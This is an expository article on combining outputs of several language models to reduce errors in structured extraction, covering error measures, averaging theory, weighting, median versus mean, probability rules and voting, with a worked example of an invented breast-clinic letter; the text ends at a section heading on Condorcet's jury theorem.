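# Combining the outputs of several language models to reduce error in structured extraction

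## What is being combined, and what counts as an error

Structured extraction turns free text or a scanned document into values for a fixed set of fields. Cancer registries depend on it because pathologists record much of their information about tumours in prose. Firms also depend on it to copy invoices into their accounting systems. People have long done this work by hand or by writing rules for each type of document. A large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can do it from a written description of the fields and needs no retraining when the fields change.

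Combining language models can reduce extraction errors because two models given the same document often get different fields wrong. An *ensemble* is a set of predictors, called *members*, and a rule for combining their outputs. Ensembles are older than language models. In *Ensemble Data Mining Methods*, Oza compared an ensemble to a committee whose members should each be as competent as possible but should also complement one another, because if they always agree, any one of them would be enough.

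### A letter and three records

Extraction begins with a *schema*, the list of fields to fill. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company LlamaIndex, gives each field a name, a type and a plain-language description of what belongs in it. The filled fields for one document form a *record*. If the document does not contain the information for a field, the correct value is *null*.

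Take an invented letter from a breast clinic, dated 14 March 2025. Surgery on 3 March removed a lesion 22 mm across, of which the invasive part measured 17 mm, and the pathologist diagnosed invasive ductal carcinoma. The patient takes letrozole, amlodipine and metformin; she stopped ramipril in January. Nothing in the letter concerns smoking. The schema asks for the diagnosis (a category), the size of the invasive tumour (a number), the date of surgery, the current drugs (a list) and smoking status. Three models return these records:

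| Field | Correct value | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | invasive ductal carcinoma | invasive ductal carcinoma | invasive ductal carcinoma | invasive lobular carcinoma |
| Invasive tumour size (mm) | 17 | 22 | 17 | 22 |
| Date of surgery | 3 March 2025 | 3 March 2025 | 14 March 2025 | 3 March 2025 |
| Current drugs | letrozole, amlodipine, metformin | letrozole, amlodipine, metformin | letrozole, amlodipine | letrozole, amlodipine, metformin, ramipril |
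| Smoking status | null | null | never smoked | null |

The slip over tumour size is realistic. Posta, Figler and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*, ran a model over 2,073 Hungarian pathology reports and compared seven fields with a hand-made database. Size was the hardest field, with 78.1% exact matches. Many reports list several diameters, and the model and the human curators sometimes chose different ones, such as those of the invasive part and the whole lesion.

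### Where the differences come from

Some of the disagreement between outputs is due to chance. A model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every candidate token, and the software draws one at random. The *temperature* setting controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, reports that commercial services still give varying answers at that setting. Some models don't let the user change the temperature. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on lung clinic notes and had to leave three OpenAI models at 1.0. They asked every model each question ten times to see how consistent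 the answers were.

Asking one model the same question several times with randomness switched on is *repeated sampling*. It needs only one model, but there is a limit to what it can correct. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a comparison of human and model judgments about words such as "only", found a model's answers highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2, with 20 samples per item at each setting. The explanation given there is a general one: temperature can add randomness only to the distribution the model already has, and when nearly all the probability sits on one response, sampling keeps returning it. Posta and colleagues found something similar in extraction. Between temperatures 0 and 2, exact matches on tumour size stayed between 77.4% and 79.5%. (Flat accuracy does not prove that individual answers stood still, since gains on some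 reports could offset losses on others.)

The prompt and the model's training also affect the output. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (Murin, 2026) tested these effects separately on hospital discharge summaries, running three wordings of one schema through two sizes of one vendor's model at temperature 0. For the main reason for admission, a choice among 47 tags, swapping the model changed the answer on 46% to 48% of notes. Swapping the prompt changed it on about one note in eight with the larger model and on a quarter to a third of notes with the smaller. Murin had no reference answers, so these figures measure changed answers rather than errors. Some of the difference between the models also seems to come from weakness in the smaller one, which put 44% of its tags in catch-all categories, compared with 26% for the larger.

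Other studies found that the prompt matters more. Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, tested 22 models with five prompting strategies and concluded that the strategy mattered more than model size. But they scored both the form and the content of the output, and for weaker models the choice of strategy mainly improved the form while producing more wrong values. Their result therefore conflicts with Murin less than it first appears to. In *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence*, prompt design shifted extraction scores on single notes by up to 13%, and performance fell consistently when the schema required one categorical answer instead of a yes-or-no field for each label.

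The share of variance due to chance depends on the task. For creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 41% of the variance in originality to the choice of model, 36% to the prompt and 11% to sampling. For the quantity of output, it attributes 34% to sampling. Sampling's share is probably smaller in extraction, because extracting data from a clinic letter leaves less room for chance than a creative task does.

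If Model A almost always interprets "tumour size" in the example letter as the size of the whole lesion, ten samples will all return 22 mm. A prompt that specifies "invasive part only" might fix this. A differently trained model might avoid the mistake, although Model C makes it too.

### Measuring the error

An output can follow the required format and still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on text, scanned pages and meeting transcripts. Across these sources, GPT-5.4 followed the required format 99.3% of the time, but 79.8% of its values were correct, and only 46.9% of its records had every value correct.

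The last two figures use different measures. *Field accuracy* is the number of correct fields divided by the number of fields. On the letter, Model A scores 4 out of 5, and Models B and C each score 2 out of 5. *Whole-record accuracy* counts a record only if every field is right, so all three models score zero. The gap between the two measures widens quickly as schemas grow. If a record has five fields, each right 80% of the time and failing independently, only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of records are entirely correct.

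Both measures need a rule for what counts as a match, and the rule has to depend on the type of field. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench* (unrelated to the LlamaIndex benchmark of the same name), write the rule into the schema, with exact match for identifiers, a small tolerance for amounts, and sameness of meaning for names. The choice of rule can greatly change the result. Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, combined three models' answers on 30 multiple sclerosis clinic letters and counted 36 deviations from the reference in 540 values. Only eight errors remained after they accepted other answers that the letter could support and dates that were off by no more than a month, since doctors write things like "at the end of the month". Categories raise a similar difficulty. Posta and colleagues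 scored "pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma" as a mismatch where the database had only "adenocarcinoma", though the longer answer is just more specific.

For numbers, right-or-wrong scoring discards the size of the miss. *Squared error* keeps it:

squared error = (extracted value − true value)²

Models A and C each have a squared error of (22 − 17)² = 25 on tumour size, and Model B has 0. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so an error of 10 mm counts four times as much as one of 5 mm. Large errors are common in extraction. In Posta and colleagues' study, 83.5% to 85.3% of the extracted sizes fell within 5 mm of the reference and 87.3% to 88.7% within 10 mm, so roughly half of the inexact answers were off by more than 10 mm. Errors of that size suggest that the model extracted the wrong measurement rather than slightly misreading the right one.

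Lists need two numbers:

precision = correct items returned ÷ all items returned

recall = correct items returned ÷ all items that belong in the list

Model B leaves out metformin, so its precision is 2/2 and its recall is 2/3. Model C adds a drug the patient has stopped, so its precision is 3/4 and its recall is 3/3. The harmonic mean of precision and recall, *F1*, is 0.80 for B and 0.86 for C. Field accuracy gives no partial credit, so both lists count as wrong.

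Null values are awkward to score. Ferguson and colleagues separate *omission*, where the document has a value and the output lacks it, from *hallucination*, where the output has a value and the document does not. Model B's "never smoked" is a hallucination. Under Zhang and colleagues' rules it lowers both precision and recall, while a correct null earns the same credit as any other correct value. The boundary between a null and a value is not always clear, however. Murin's schema included 17 yes-or-no questions with "not documented" as a third option. When two prompts disagreed on one of these, 68.6% of the disagreements were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". Much of the apparent disagreement about patients is therefore about how to record missing information.

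The reference can also be wrong here. In Posta and colleagues' database, the curators left the tumour stage blank for 1,136 reports, and the model supplied a value for 713 of them. Nobody checked whether these values were hallucinations or facts the curators had missed, and the accuracy figures exclude them.

### Better than the average member, or better than the best

Suppose a method of merging the three records gets three of the five fields right, an accuracy of 60%. The *average member*, defined as the mean accuracy of all members, scores (4 + 2 + 2)/15, or 53%. The *best member*, Model A, scores 80%. The ensemble is more accurate than the average member but less accurate than the best, so one author could report that combining helped and another could report that it hurt, using the same data.

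The same split appears with numbers. The mean of the three tumour sizes is 20.3 mm, and its squared error of 11.1 is lower than the three models' average of 16.7 but much higher than Model B's zero.

The right baseline depends on what the user would do without an ensemble. Someone with no scored examples would pick a model more or less at random, can expect the average member's accuracy, and should compare the ensemble with that. Someone who has tested the candidates can deploy the best one, so an ensemble that beats only the average would be a waste of money. The best model may also vary by field, as when Model A is the most accurate overall but has the tumour size wrong.

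Poser and colleagues combined three models by accepting any answer that at least two of them gave. The models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made 58, 60 and 52 errors respectively. The consensus made 36, which is 36% fewer than the average model and 31% fewer than the best. The gain is real on either baseline but slightly overstated, because the researchers tuned the prompt on the same 30 letters and did not count three values on which no two models agreed.

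An ensemble can be more accurate than its average member but less accurate than its best one, and classical theory can obscure this distinction. *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2000) gives a condition, taken from Hansen and Salamon, that it calls necessary and sufficient for an ensemble to be more accurate than any of its members. The members must be accurate, meaning better than random guessing, and diverse, meaning that they make different errors. The paper's worked example, which is related to Condorcet's jury theorem, assumes that all members have the same error rate, so the average member and the best member are equally good. When error rates differ, the condition is no longer sufficient. Suppose three models err independently on a yes-or-no field, and one is right 90% of the time while the other two are each right 60% of the time. All three are accurate and diverse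 in Dietterich's sense, but a majority vote is right 79% of the time, which is better than the average member's 70% and worse than the best member's 90%.

### Dietterich's three reasons

Dietterich gives three reasons why a combination can outperform its best member. He describes all three in terms of a learning algorithm that searches a space of possible predictors for a good one. A user of finished language models runs no such search, so each reason needs checking before it is applied to them.

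The *statistical* reason for combining models is that data is often scarce. When there are few training examples, many predictors fit them equally well, and the algorithm may choose a poor one. Averaging the predictors reduces that risk. A user choosing among finished language models has a similar problem, because there is usually only a small set of scored documents to compare them on. With 30 letters, it may be impossible to tell which of several models is best. Combining them reduces the risk of relying on a bad one, but doesn't guarantee a better result than the best one would give alone.

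The *computational* reason for combining predictors is that training can get stuck. Many algorithms improve a predictor in small steps and may stop at a solution that is only better than its neighbours. Running the search from many starting points and combining the results can come closer to the truth. This reason applies very little to language models that are already trained, because the user cannot restart their training. Repeated samples come from the same trained model, so whatever fault training left behind is present in all of them. Models from different developers come from separate training runs, so the argument keeps some force for them, to the extent that those runs ended in different places.

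The *representational* reason carries over best. Sometimes no single predictor in the space matches the true function, but a weighted combination of several does. This doesn't depend on how the members were trained, only on whether their outputs can be combined. No model in the example has the whole record right, but every correct value appears in at least one of the three outputs, so a suitable rule could in principle assemble a fully correct record. Finding that rule can be hard. Two of the three models give the tumour size as 22 mm, so a simple vote would return the wrong value.

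## Averaging numbers and probabilities

When several models return a number for the same field, the simplest way to combine their answers is to take the mean. The mean also has the most complete theory of any combining rule, because its squared error splits exactly into a few parts. This theory suits scores and probabilities well but suits numbers copied from a document rather poorly, even though the mathematics holds for both.

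### The mean against the average member

Suppose M members return the values x₁ to x_M, with mean x̄, and the true value is t. Each member's error is its distance from the mean plus the mean's own distance from the truth:

xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − t)

Squaring both sides gives

(xᵢ − t)² = (xᵢ − x̄)² + (x̄ − t)² + 2(xᵢ − x̄)(x̄ − t)

Now average over the members. The last term disappears, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

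(x̄ − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)²

The squared error of the mean therefore equals the members' mean squared error minus their mean squared spread around the mean. Krogh and Vedelsby introduced this *ambiguity decomposition* in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1995) and called the spread the *ambiguity*. The proof above follows Brown, Wyatt and colleagues, who give it in *Diversity Creation Methods* (2004) for any weighted average whose weights add up to one.

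For the three tumour sizes in the example letter, the members' mean squared error is 16.7 and their ambiguity is 5.6. The difference, 11.1, is the squared error of their mean.

Because the ambiguity cannot be negative, the mean's squared error on any item is never higher than the average squared error of the members, however bad or similar they are. The mean can still do worse than the best member. It beats the best member only when the ambiguity is larger than the gap between the average member's error and the best member's error. On the tumour size, Model B has no error, so the gap is 16.7. The ambiguity is only 5.6, so the mean does worse than Model B. Brown and colleagues therefore read the result as a comparison with choosing a member at random.

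The ambiguity depends only on the members' outputs. Someone with thousands of unscored letters can therefore calculate how much squared error averaging removes relative to the average member without knowing any correct values, but not how much error remains. Krogh and Vedelsby also note that the ambiguity is a lower bound on the members' average squared error. Wide disagreement therefore proves that some members are badly wrong, but members that agree closely may all have made the same mistake.

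Disagreement among members can reduce an ensemble's error, but increasing it usually makes the members less accurate too, and the two effects can cancel. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small neural networks on 200 examples of a simple function and held back different examples from each network to increase disagreement. Holding back 40 examples per network gave the same ensemble error as holding back none. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles of small and larger networks on handwritten digits. The small networks disagreed more, but the ensemble of larger networks had lower error because its members were individually more accurate.

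### Bias, variance and correlated errors

The ambiguity decomposition describes one set of answers that the members have already given. To predict what adding another member would do, it helps to treat each answer as partly random. A model's *bias* on a document is the difference between its expected answer and the true value, and its *variance* is the expected squared deviation of its answers from that expected answer. The *covariance* of two models measures how far their deviations go in the same direction at the same time. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, expressed the error of an averaged ensemble in these terms. Leaving out noise in the true values, the formula is

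expected squared error of the mean = (average bias)² + (average variance)/M + (1 − 1/M) × (average covariance)

If every member has the same variance s² and every pair has the same correlation r, each covariance is rs². The two right-hand terms then combine into the variance of the mean:

variance of the mean = s²(r + (1 − r)/M)

Adding members shrinks only the term containing 1 − r. The table gives the variance of the mean as a fraction of one member's variance.

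| Correlation r | 2 members | 3 members | 10 members | No limit on members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

At a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten members reduces the variance less than averaging two independent members would. The same reasoning applied to votes gives the *effective number of votes*, the number of independent voters that would carry as much information. *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators* concludes that members should be as weakly correlated as possible, since the covariance part does not shrink to zero as estimators are added.

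The bias term does not depend on the number of members, so if every member extracts the size of the whole lesion instead of the invasive part, the mean of a hundred answers has the same bias as one answer. Sampling one model repeatedly has the same limit, because averaging removes only the random variation between its answers.

Averaging can cancel biases that differ between models. Suppose one model tends to overstate a severity score by 3 points and another tends to understate it by 1. Their squared biases average 5, but their mean overstates the score by only 1 point, so its squared bias is 1. Wood and colleagues prove more generally that averaging reduces squared bias below the models' average whenever their expected answers differ, but not when the models are of the same kind and differ only through chance. This is the formal case for combining different models instead of sampling one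 model repeatedly, though it depends on the models having different biases.

People usually measure error correlation over a collection of documents. In such a measurement, a misreading that recurs whenever a letter has a certain phrasing appears as correlation between models, while a constant offset appears as bias, and averaging does not remove either kind of error.

### When an average of two models beats the better one

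The same algebra gives an exact condition for beating the best member in the simplest case. Take two unbiased models. Let the better one's errors have standard deviation s, the worse one's ks, with k at least 1, and let their correlation be r. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give the variance of a weighted average of two forecasts, with weight w on the first:

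variance = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)rσ₁σ₂

Setting w to one half, σ₁ to s and σ₂ to ks turns this into s²(1 + k² + 2rk)/4. The better model alone has variance s². The equal average therefore wins when

1 + k² + 2rk < 4

Solving for k gives the largest error ratio at which averaging still pays.

| Correlation r | Error ratio k must be below | Ratio of squared errors must be below |
|---|---|---|
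| 0 | 1.73 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.70 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.23 |

If two models' errors are independent, averaging their outputs can beat the first model alone even when the second has nearly three times the squared error. At a correlation of 0.8, the second model's squared error can be at most 23% higher than the first's. This margin shrinks to zero as the correlation approaches 1, and at a correlation of 1 averaging never beats the better model.

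Forecast errors are rarely independent. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of work, notes that ideal forecasts would fall on opposite sides of the truth so that their errors cancel, but that forecasters usually work from overlapping information with similar methods. Two language models reading the same letter have the same information about the patient, so any independence in their errors has to come from differences in how they interpret it.

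### Optimal weights, and why equal weights often win

If one model is better than another, giving it more weight seems natural. Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for pairs of forecasts in 1969, by choosing the weight that makes the variance of the combined error as small as possible. For the two models above, the weight on the better one is

w = (k² − rk)/(1 + k² − 2rk)

When the errors are uncorrelated, each model's weight is inversely proportional to its squared error. Correlation widens the gap between the weights. Once the correlation r exceeds 1/k, the worse model's weight becomes negative, so the best combination subtracts some of the worse answer from the better one to cancel the error they share. For example, with k = 1.5 and r = 0.8, the weights are about 1.24 and −0.24.

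When the variances and correlations are known, the optimal combination is never worse than the best member, because putting all the weight on that member is one of the options. Equal weighting lacks this guarantee. But users have to estimate the optimal weights from scored examples, and those estimates contain errors. Forecasters have found so often that a plain average beats the theoretically better weights that they call this the *forecast combination puzzle*.

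Claeskens and colleagues explain the puzzle by treating the weight itself as random. If the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts, it adds an extra term to the variance of the combination:

extra variance = variance of the weight × variance of (x₁ − x₂)

If the weight also varies with the forecasts, as it may when both come from the same data, the combination can be biased even when the individual forecasts are not. An equal average has neither problem because its weights are fixed in advance.

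A small error in estimating the best weights can cancel the gain from using them. Suppose the worse model's errors are 10% larger (k = 1.1) and the correlation is 0.5. The best weights are then about 0.59 and 0.41, which give a variance of 0.818s², about 1% lower than the 0.828s² from an equal average. The variance of the difference between the two answers is 1.11s², so the gain disappears if the estimated weight has a standard deviation above about 0.09. With 30 scored letters and well-behaved errors, the usual regression formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.16, and it would take more than 80 letters to break even with equal weights. Extraction errors include occasional very large misses, which would make the estimate even less stable.

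Smith and Wallis (2009) expected a simple average to be more accurate than a combination with estimated weights. If weights are estimated, they advised ignoring the correlations between forecast errors and weighting each forecast by one over its squared error. Claeskens and colleagues' theory supports both conclusions. Ignoring the correlations is wrong in theory, but it leaves fewer quantities to estimate.

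Simple combinations have mostly done well in forecasting competitions. Wang and colleagues report that the simple average outperformed the individual methods in the first Makridakis competition, which used 1,001 time series. In the fourth, M4, which used 100,000 series, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly data and a median of four simple methods came sixth for point forecasts overall. *Quantitative Methods in Finance (2026)* repeats a conclusion from the literature that there is "only a very modest case" for anything but equal weighting.

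M4 also produced the best evidence for learning the weights. Its second-placed method learned weights for nine forecasting methods from 42 features of each series, and all of the top three used information from the whole dataset instead of treating each series separately. Estimation error matters less with that much data. Someone extracting the same score from a hundred thousand scored documents might be in a similar position, but someone with 30 letters is not. *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* describes the choice as a trade-off, in which equal weights minimise estimation error but ignore what could be learned from the data. A compromise is to estimate the weights and then move them partway towards equality.

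A constant bias is easier to deal with than unequal accuracy. Bates and Granger first check each set of forecasts for bias and correct any they find. If a model scores severity half a point too high on average, we can subtract half a point from its answers, which requires estimating only one number. This doesn't help when a model is right on most letters but picks the wrong measurement on the rest, which is how extraction usually goes wrong.

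### Mean, median and vote

Suppose a letter gives a tumour size of 12 mm, and three models return 12, 12 and 120. The third has perhaps dropped the decimal point from "12.0". The mean is 48, which no model returned and which is not in the letter. The median (the middle value when the answers are in order) and the value with the most votes are both 12.

The ambiguity decomposition still holds. The members' mean squared error is 108²/3 = 3,888, the ambiguity is 2,592, and the mean's squared error is the difference, 1,296. Averaging has removed two-thirds of the squared error but produced a useless answer. By exact match, the mean is worse than the average member, because two of the three members are right and the mean is wrong.

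The theory still holds here, but the measure of error is the wrong one. Wood and colleagues complain that people often cite the ambiguity decomposition to explain why all ensembles work, although it applies only to squared error and the arithmetic mean. They match each measure of error with the combined answer that is closest to the members' answers on that measure: the mean for squared error, the median for absolute error (the size of the miss), and the most common answer for right-or-wrong scoring.

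Choosing the matching rule doesn't restore the guarantee. Wood and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong scoring, the effect of disagreement always depends on the true answer, and it can be harmful. In the example letter, the median and the most common tumour size are both 22 mm, which is wrong, while the average member is right one time in three. The median's absolute error is 5 mm, while the members' average is 3.3 mm.

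A minority of extreme answers cannot move the median far. If three models return 12, 12 and 120, changing the 120 to 12,000 leaves the median at 12 but raises the mean from 48 to 4,008. The median also works when answers differ slightly. If the models return 12, 13 and 120, no value has more votes than another, but the median is 13. With an even number of models, the median is usually defined as the mean of the two middle values. For 17 and 22 that is 19.5, so the median, like the mean, can be a value that no model returned.

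Forecasters have not settled whether the mean or the median is better in general. The statistician Francis Galton favoured the median after studying 787 guesses of an ox's weight, where the middle guess was within nine pounds of the truth. Of the later studies in Wang and colleagues' review, some favour the mean, some favour the median and some find no significant difference. One compromise is the *trimmed mean*, which drops the most extreme answers from each end before averaging. Another is the *winsorised mean*, which replaces them with the nearest remaining value. Both did well when forecasts varied widely. They need more than a few answers, since dropping the highest and lowest of three leaves only the median.

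In extraction, whether to average depends on where the number comes from. A size, dose or invoice total is usually written in the document, and a wrong answer is usually a different number from the same page, as the large misses in Posta and colleagues' study suggest. A value halfway between two candidates is then almost certain to be wrong. The same problem affects dates. The three surgery dates in the example letter, 3 March, 14 March and 3 March, average to 6 March, when no surgery took place. The mean makes sense when the field records a judgment on a scale, such as how severe a patient's symptoms sound, and a value between two judgments is also reasonable.

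### Measured gains on graded scores

One such task is rating how hard a text is to read. For *Ace-CEFR* (Kogan, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025), language-teaching experts graded 890 short English passages from 1, for beginners, to 6, for the most advanced learners. The correct value for each passage is the average of at least two experts' grades. The researchers set aside half of the passages for testing and asked PaLM 2-L, a Google language model from 2023, to grade them. Only 64 of the 445 training examples fitted into the prompt, so the researchers drew those at random. A single run had a mean squared error of 0.98. Averaging three runs, each with a fresh draw of examples, reduced it to 0.78.

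That is a 20% reduction using one model and a few extra queries. The variance formula gives a rough estimate of how much further the error could fall. If the error consists of a fixed part and a part that shrinks as 1/M, going from one run to three removes two-thirds of the shrinking part. The error fell by 0.20, so the shrinking part was 0.30 with one run and the fixed part is 0.68. Kogan and colleagues expected more runs to improve the result further, but on this estimate even an unlimited number would leave an error of 0.68.

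A better prompt reduced the error more. The researchers noticed that the model did badly on single words and wrote a separate prompt for them, which cut the error from 0.78 to 0.48. Rerunning the model could not have fixed the poor results on single words, because they came largely from a bias shared by every run.

They also combined different kinds of model. BERT, a small language model they had trained on the task, had an error of 0.36 on the passages used for this test. A weighted average of BERT and PaLM 2-L, with weights fitted on 100 separate passages, reduced the error to 0.33. Adding a simple formula based on word and sentence length did not improve the result beyond noise.

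The condition for two models helps explain this result. The formula's squared error was 0.81, so its typical error was about 1.5 times BERT's, and an equal average of the two could beat BERT only if their errors had a correlation below 0.25. Fitted weights keep such a weak member from doing harm by giving it very little influence, but this also limits how much it can help. PaLM 2-L was close enough to BERT in accuracy to be useful, but their errors were probably correlated because the researchers had trained BERT partly on 10,000 passages that PaLM 2-L had graded. The gain of 0.03 is small compared with the uncertainty in BERT's score, whose 90% interval on the full test set ran from 0.32 to 0.41. Kogan and colleagues judged the combination too complex for routine use.

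### Averaging probabilities

Categories such as diagnoses have no mean, but the probabilities models assign to them can be averaged. Suppose each model gives a probability for ductal and for lobular carcinoma. The *sum rule* averages each category's probabilities over the models and picks the category with the highest average. The *product rule* multiplies them instead. A *normalised geometric mean* takes the Mth root of each product, where M is the number of models, and rescales the results to add up to one. This ranks the categories in the same order as the product rule but gives less extreme probabilities.

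The sum and product rules differ most when one model is nearly certain. If three models give ductal carcinoma probabilities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.01, the average is 0.60 and the sum rule picks ductal. The product is 0.0081 for ductal and 0.0099 for lobular, so the product rule picks lobular. If the third probability is 0.05 instead of 0.01, the product rule picks ductal by a wide margin, while the average rises only to 0.62. A small error in one very low probability can reverse the product rule's answer.

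Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) compared several such rules in *On Combining Classifiers* and found that the sum rule performed best. This was surprising because its derivation rests on the most restrictive assumptions of all the rules they considered. They attributed the result to differences in how sensitive the rules are to errors in the estimated probabilities, which the example illustrates.

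This result does not always hold. In *Handwritten digit recognition by combined classifiers*, van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues (1998) got their best results from the mean, the median and the product, with the product best for one type of classifier and the median best for another. In *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules*, Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001) proved that the average and the product select the same category when there are two models and two categories. If the models give probabilities p and q to one category, that category has the higher product when pq > (1 − p)(1 − q). This simplifies to p + q > 1, which is also the condition for it to have the higher average.

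Even when the arithmetic and normalised geometric means lead to the same category, they give it different probabilities. In an example from Wood and colleagues, two models assign probabilities of 0.70 and 0.97 to a category. The arithmetic mean is 0.835 and the normalised geometric mean is 0.896. A common score for such probabilities is *cross-entropy*, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct category, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

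| Cross-entropy (lower is better) | If the category is correct | If the other category is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 0.19 | 2.36 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.18 | 1.80 |
| Geometric mean | 0.11 | 2.27 |
| Better member | 0.03 | 1.20 |

Both means are better than the average member in both columns, and Wood and colleagues prove that this always holds for cross-entropy, apart from ties. The geometric mean gains more when the models are right, and the arithmetic mean gives more protection when they are confidently wrong. Neither matches the better member in this example, so averaging probabilities, like averaging numbers, doesn't guarantee a result as good as the best member's.

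Averaging probabilities also helps less when the models' errors are more correlated. As Brown and colleagues recount, Tumer and Ghosh analysed classifiers that average their estimated probabilities. They looked at the *added error*, the part of the error rate due to wrong probability estimates rather than to cases that no classifier could tell apart. If the classifiers are equally accurate and their estimation errors have correlation δ, averaging M of them multiplies the added error by (1 + δ(M − 1))/M. This is the equal-correlation formula from earlier with δ in place of r, since r + (1 − r)/M equals (1 + r(M − 1))/M.

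Averaging probabilities assumes that one model's 0.9 means the same as another's. A model is *calibrated* if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% are correct. If two calibrated models give ductal carcinoma 0.65 and an overconfident one gives it 0.01, the average is 0.44, so the overconfident model overrides the other two. If scored examples show that the overconfident model is right only 70% of the time when it gives probabilities this extreme, its 0.01 should be 0.30. The average is then 0.53, and ductal carcinoma is chosen. Recalibrating each model before averaging prevents the most overconfident one from deciding every close case, but it requires scored examples.

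Combining calibrated models does not always give a calibrated result. Suppose there are two equally common categories, and two calibrated models each give the same one a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the models rely on independent evidence, the correct odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%, so the average of 80% is too cautious. If they rely on exactly the same evidence, the second model adds nothing, so 80% is right and multiplying the odds is overconfident. Kittler and colleagues built their framework for classifiers that use different representations of an object. Language models reading the same letter are closer to the shared-evidence case, which is another reason to prefer averaging to multiplying.

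### Averaging one token at a time

Language models assign probabilities to candidate tokens at every step, so software can also average their predictions token by token as it builds an answer. Each model receives the same document and the answer so far, and produces a probability distribution for the next token. The software averages these distributions, with weights if desired, draws one token from the result, adds it to the answer and repeats the process. This requires access to every model's full distribution, which is easy to get when running open models but often impossible to get through a commercial service.

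Averaging the models' token probabilities is different from averaging the numbers they write. If two models would write "12" and a third "120", all three start with the same digits and differ only in whether a zero follows. The averaged distribution favours stopping at 12 if the models are about equally confident, and it never makes 48, the mean of the three numbers, a likely result. For copied values, the method therefore behaves like a vote weighted by confidence. It can still join parts of different answers, but a nonsensical mixture is less likely because each model conditions on the tokens already written.

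Models from different developers usually divide text into different tokens. One may have a single token for a drug name that another builds from three pieces, so the models share no list of options to average over. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two solutions. One maps every model's distribution onto a unified vocabulary, such as the union of all the models' tokens. The other translates the models' outputs into a shared numerical space. The paper's experiments use a method of the first kind that keeps only the most likely tokens.

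Their main result removes most of the cost. Running every model for every token is slow, and putting the models on separate processors helps less than one might expect, because the processors have to exchange data after each token. Fu and colleagues instead pick one model at random at each step, with probabilities equal to the weights, and draw the token from that model alone. The chance of getting a particular token is then

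Σ (chance of picking model i) × (probability that model i gives the token)

and this is the weighted average of the distributions. The tokens follow exactly the same distribution as before, although only one model runs at each step. When the software picks a model that has been idle, that model first has to process the tokens it missed, but it can do so in a single pass. In their tests the method was 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as running the models one after another, with about the same accuracy.

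Fu and colleagues acknowledge that picking a model at random is not equivalent to averaging the models' probabilities when the software always takes the most likely token. Suppose one model gives "17" a probability of 0.55 and "22" a probability of 0.45, while another gives them 0.10 and 0.90. The averages are 0.325 for "17" and 0.675 for "22", so averaging always returns "22". Picking a model at random and taking its most likely token returns "17" half the time. This limits the method's use in extraction, where people often set the temperature to 0 to make results repeatable. They must then either run every model at every step or accept answers that vary at random.

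The accuracy gains were uneven. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four question sets for two small Qwen models, one general and one specialised in mathematics, and for a conventional average of their token distributions.

| Question set | General model | Mathematics model | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.77 | 79.39 | 83.14 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 66.75 | 39.54 | 66.05 |
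| BBH (reasoning) | 51.94 | 39.75 | 52.74 |
| ARC (general knowledge) | 81.81 | 46.23 | 81.14 |

When the two models were equally good, averaging beat the better one by 3.4 points. When the mathematics model was far weaker, the result ranged from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 0.7. These results are consistent with the condition for two models, although that condition was derived for squared error, not for percentages of correct answers. Combining three models with different vocabularies improved on the best one by 0.8 to 1.6 points at the same setting. In another test, adding a third model to a pair helped on only one of the four question sets.

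These gains are somewhat inflated because Fu and colleagues tried ensemble weights in steps of 0.1 and reported the results for the best ones. The models were also small and are now old, and none of the question sets involved extraction. Many tokens in an extracted record are field names and punctuation that all the models agree on, so averaging can change the outcome only at the few tokens that determine a value.

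## Voting on fields with a right answer

When a field has one right answer and a near miss counts as wrong, the natural way to combine models is to count how many gave each answer. A *majority vote* accepts an answer only if more than half of the models gave it, while a *plurality vote* accepts the most common answer, even if fewer than half gave it. Both methods need only the models' answers, so they work with commercial services that don't provide probabilities. But voting lacks the guarantee that averaging has, because disagreement among the models can raise a vote's error rate as well as lower it.

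### Condorcet's jury theorem

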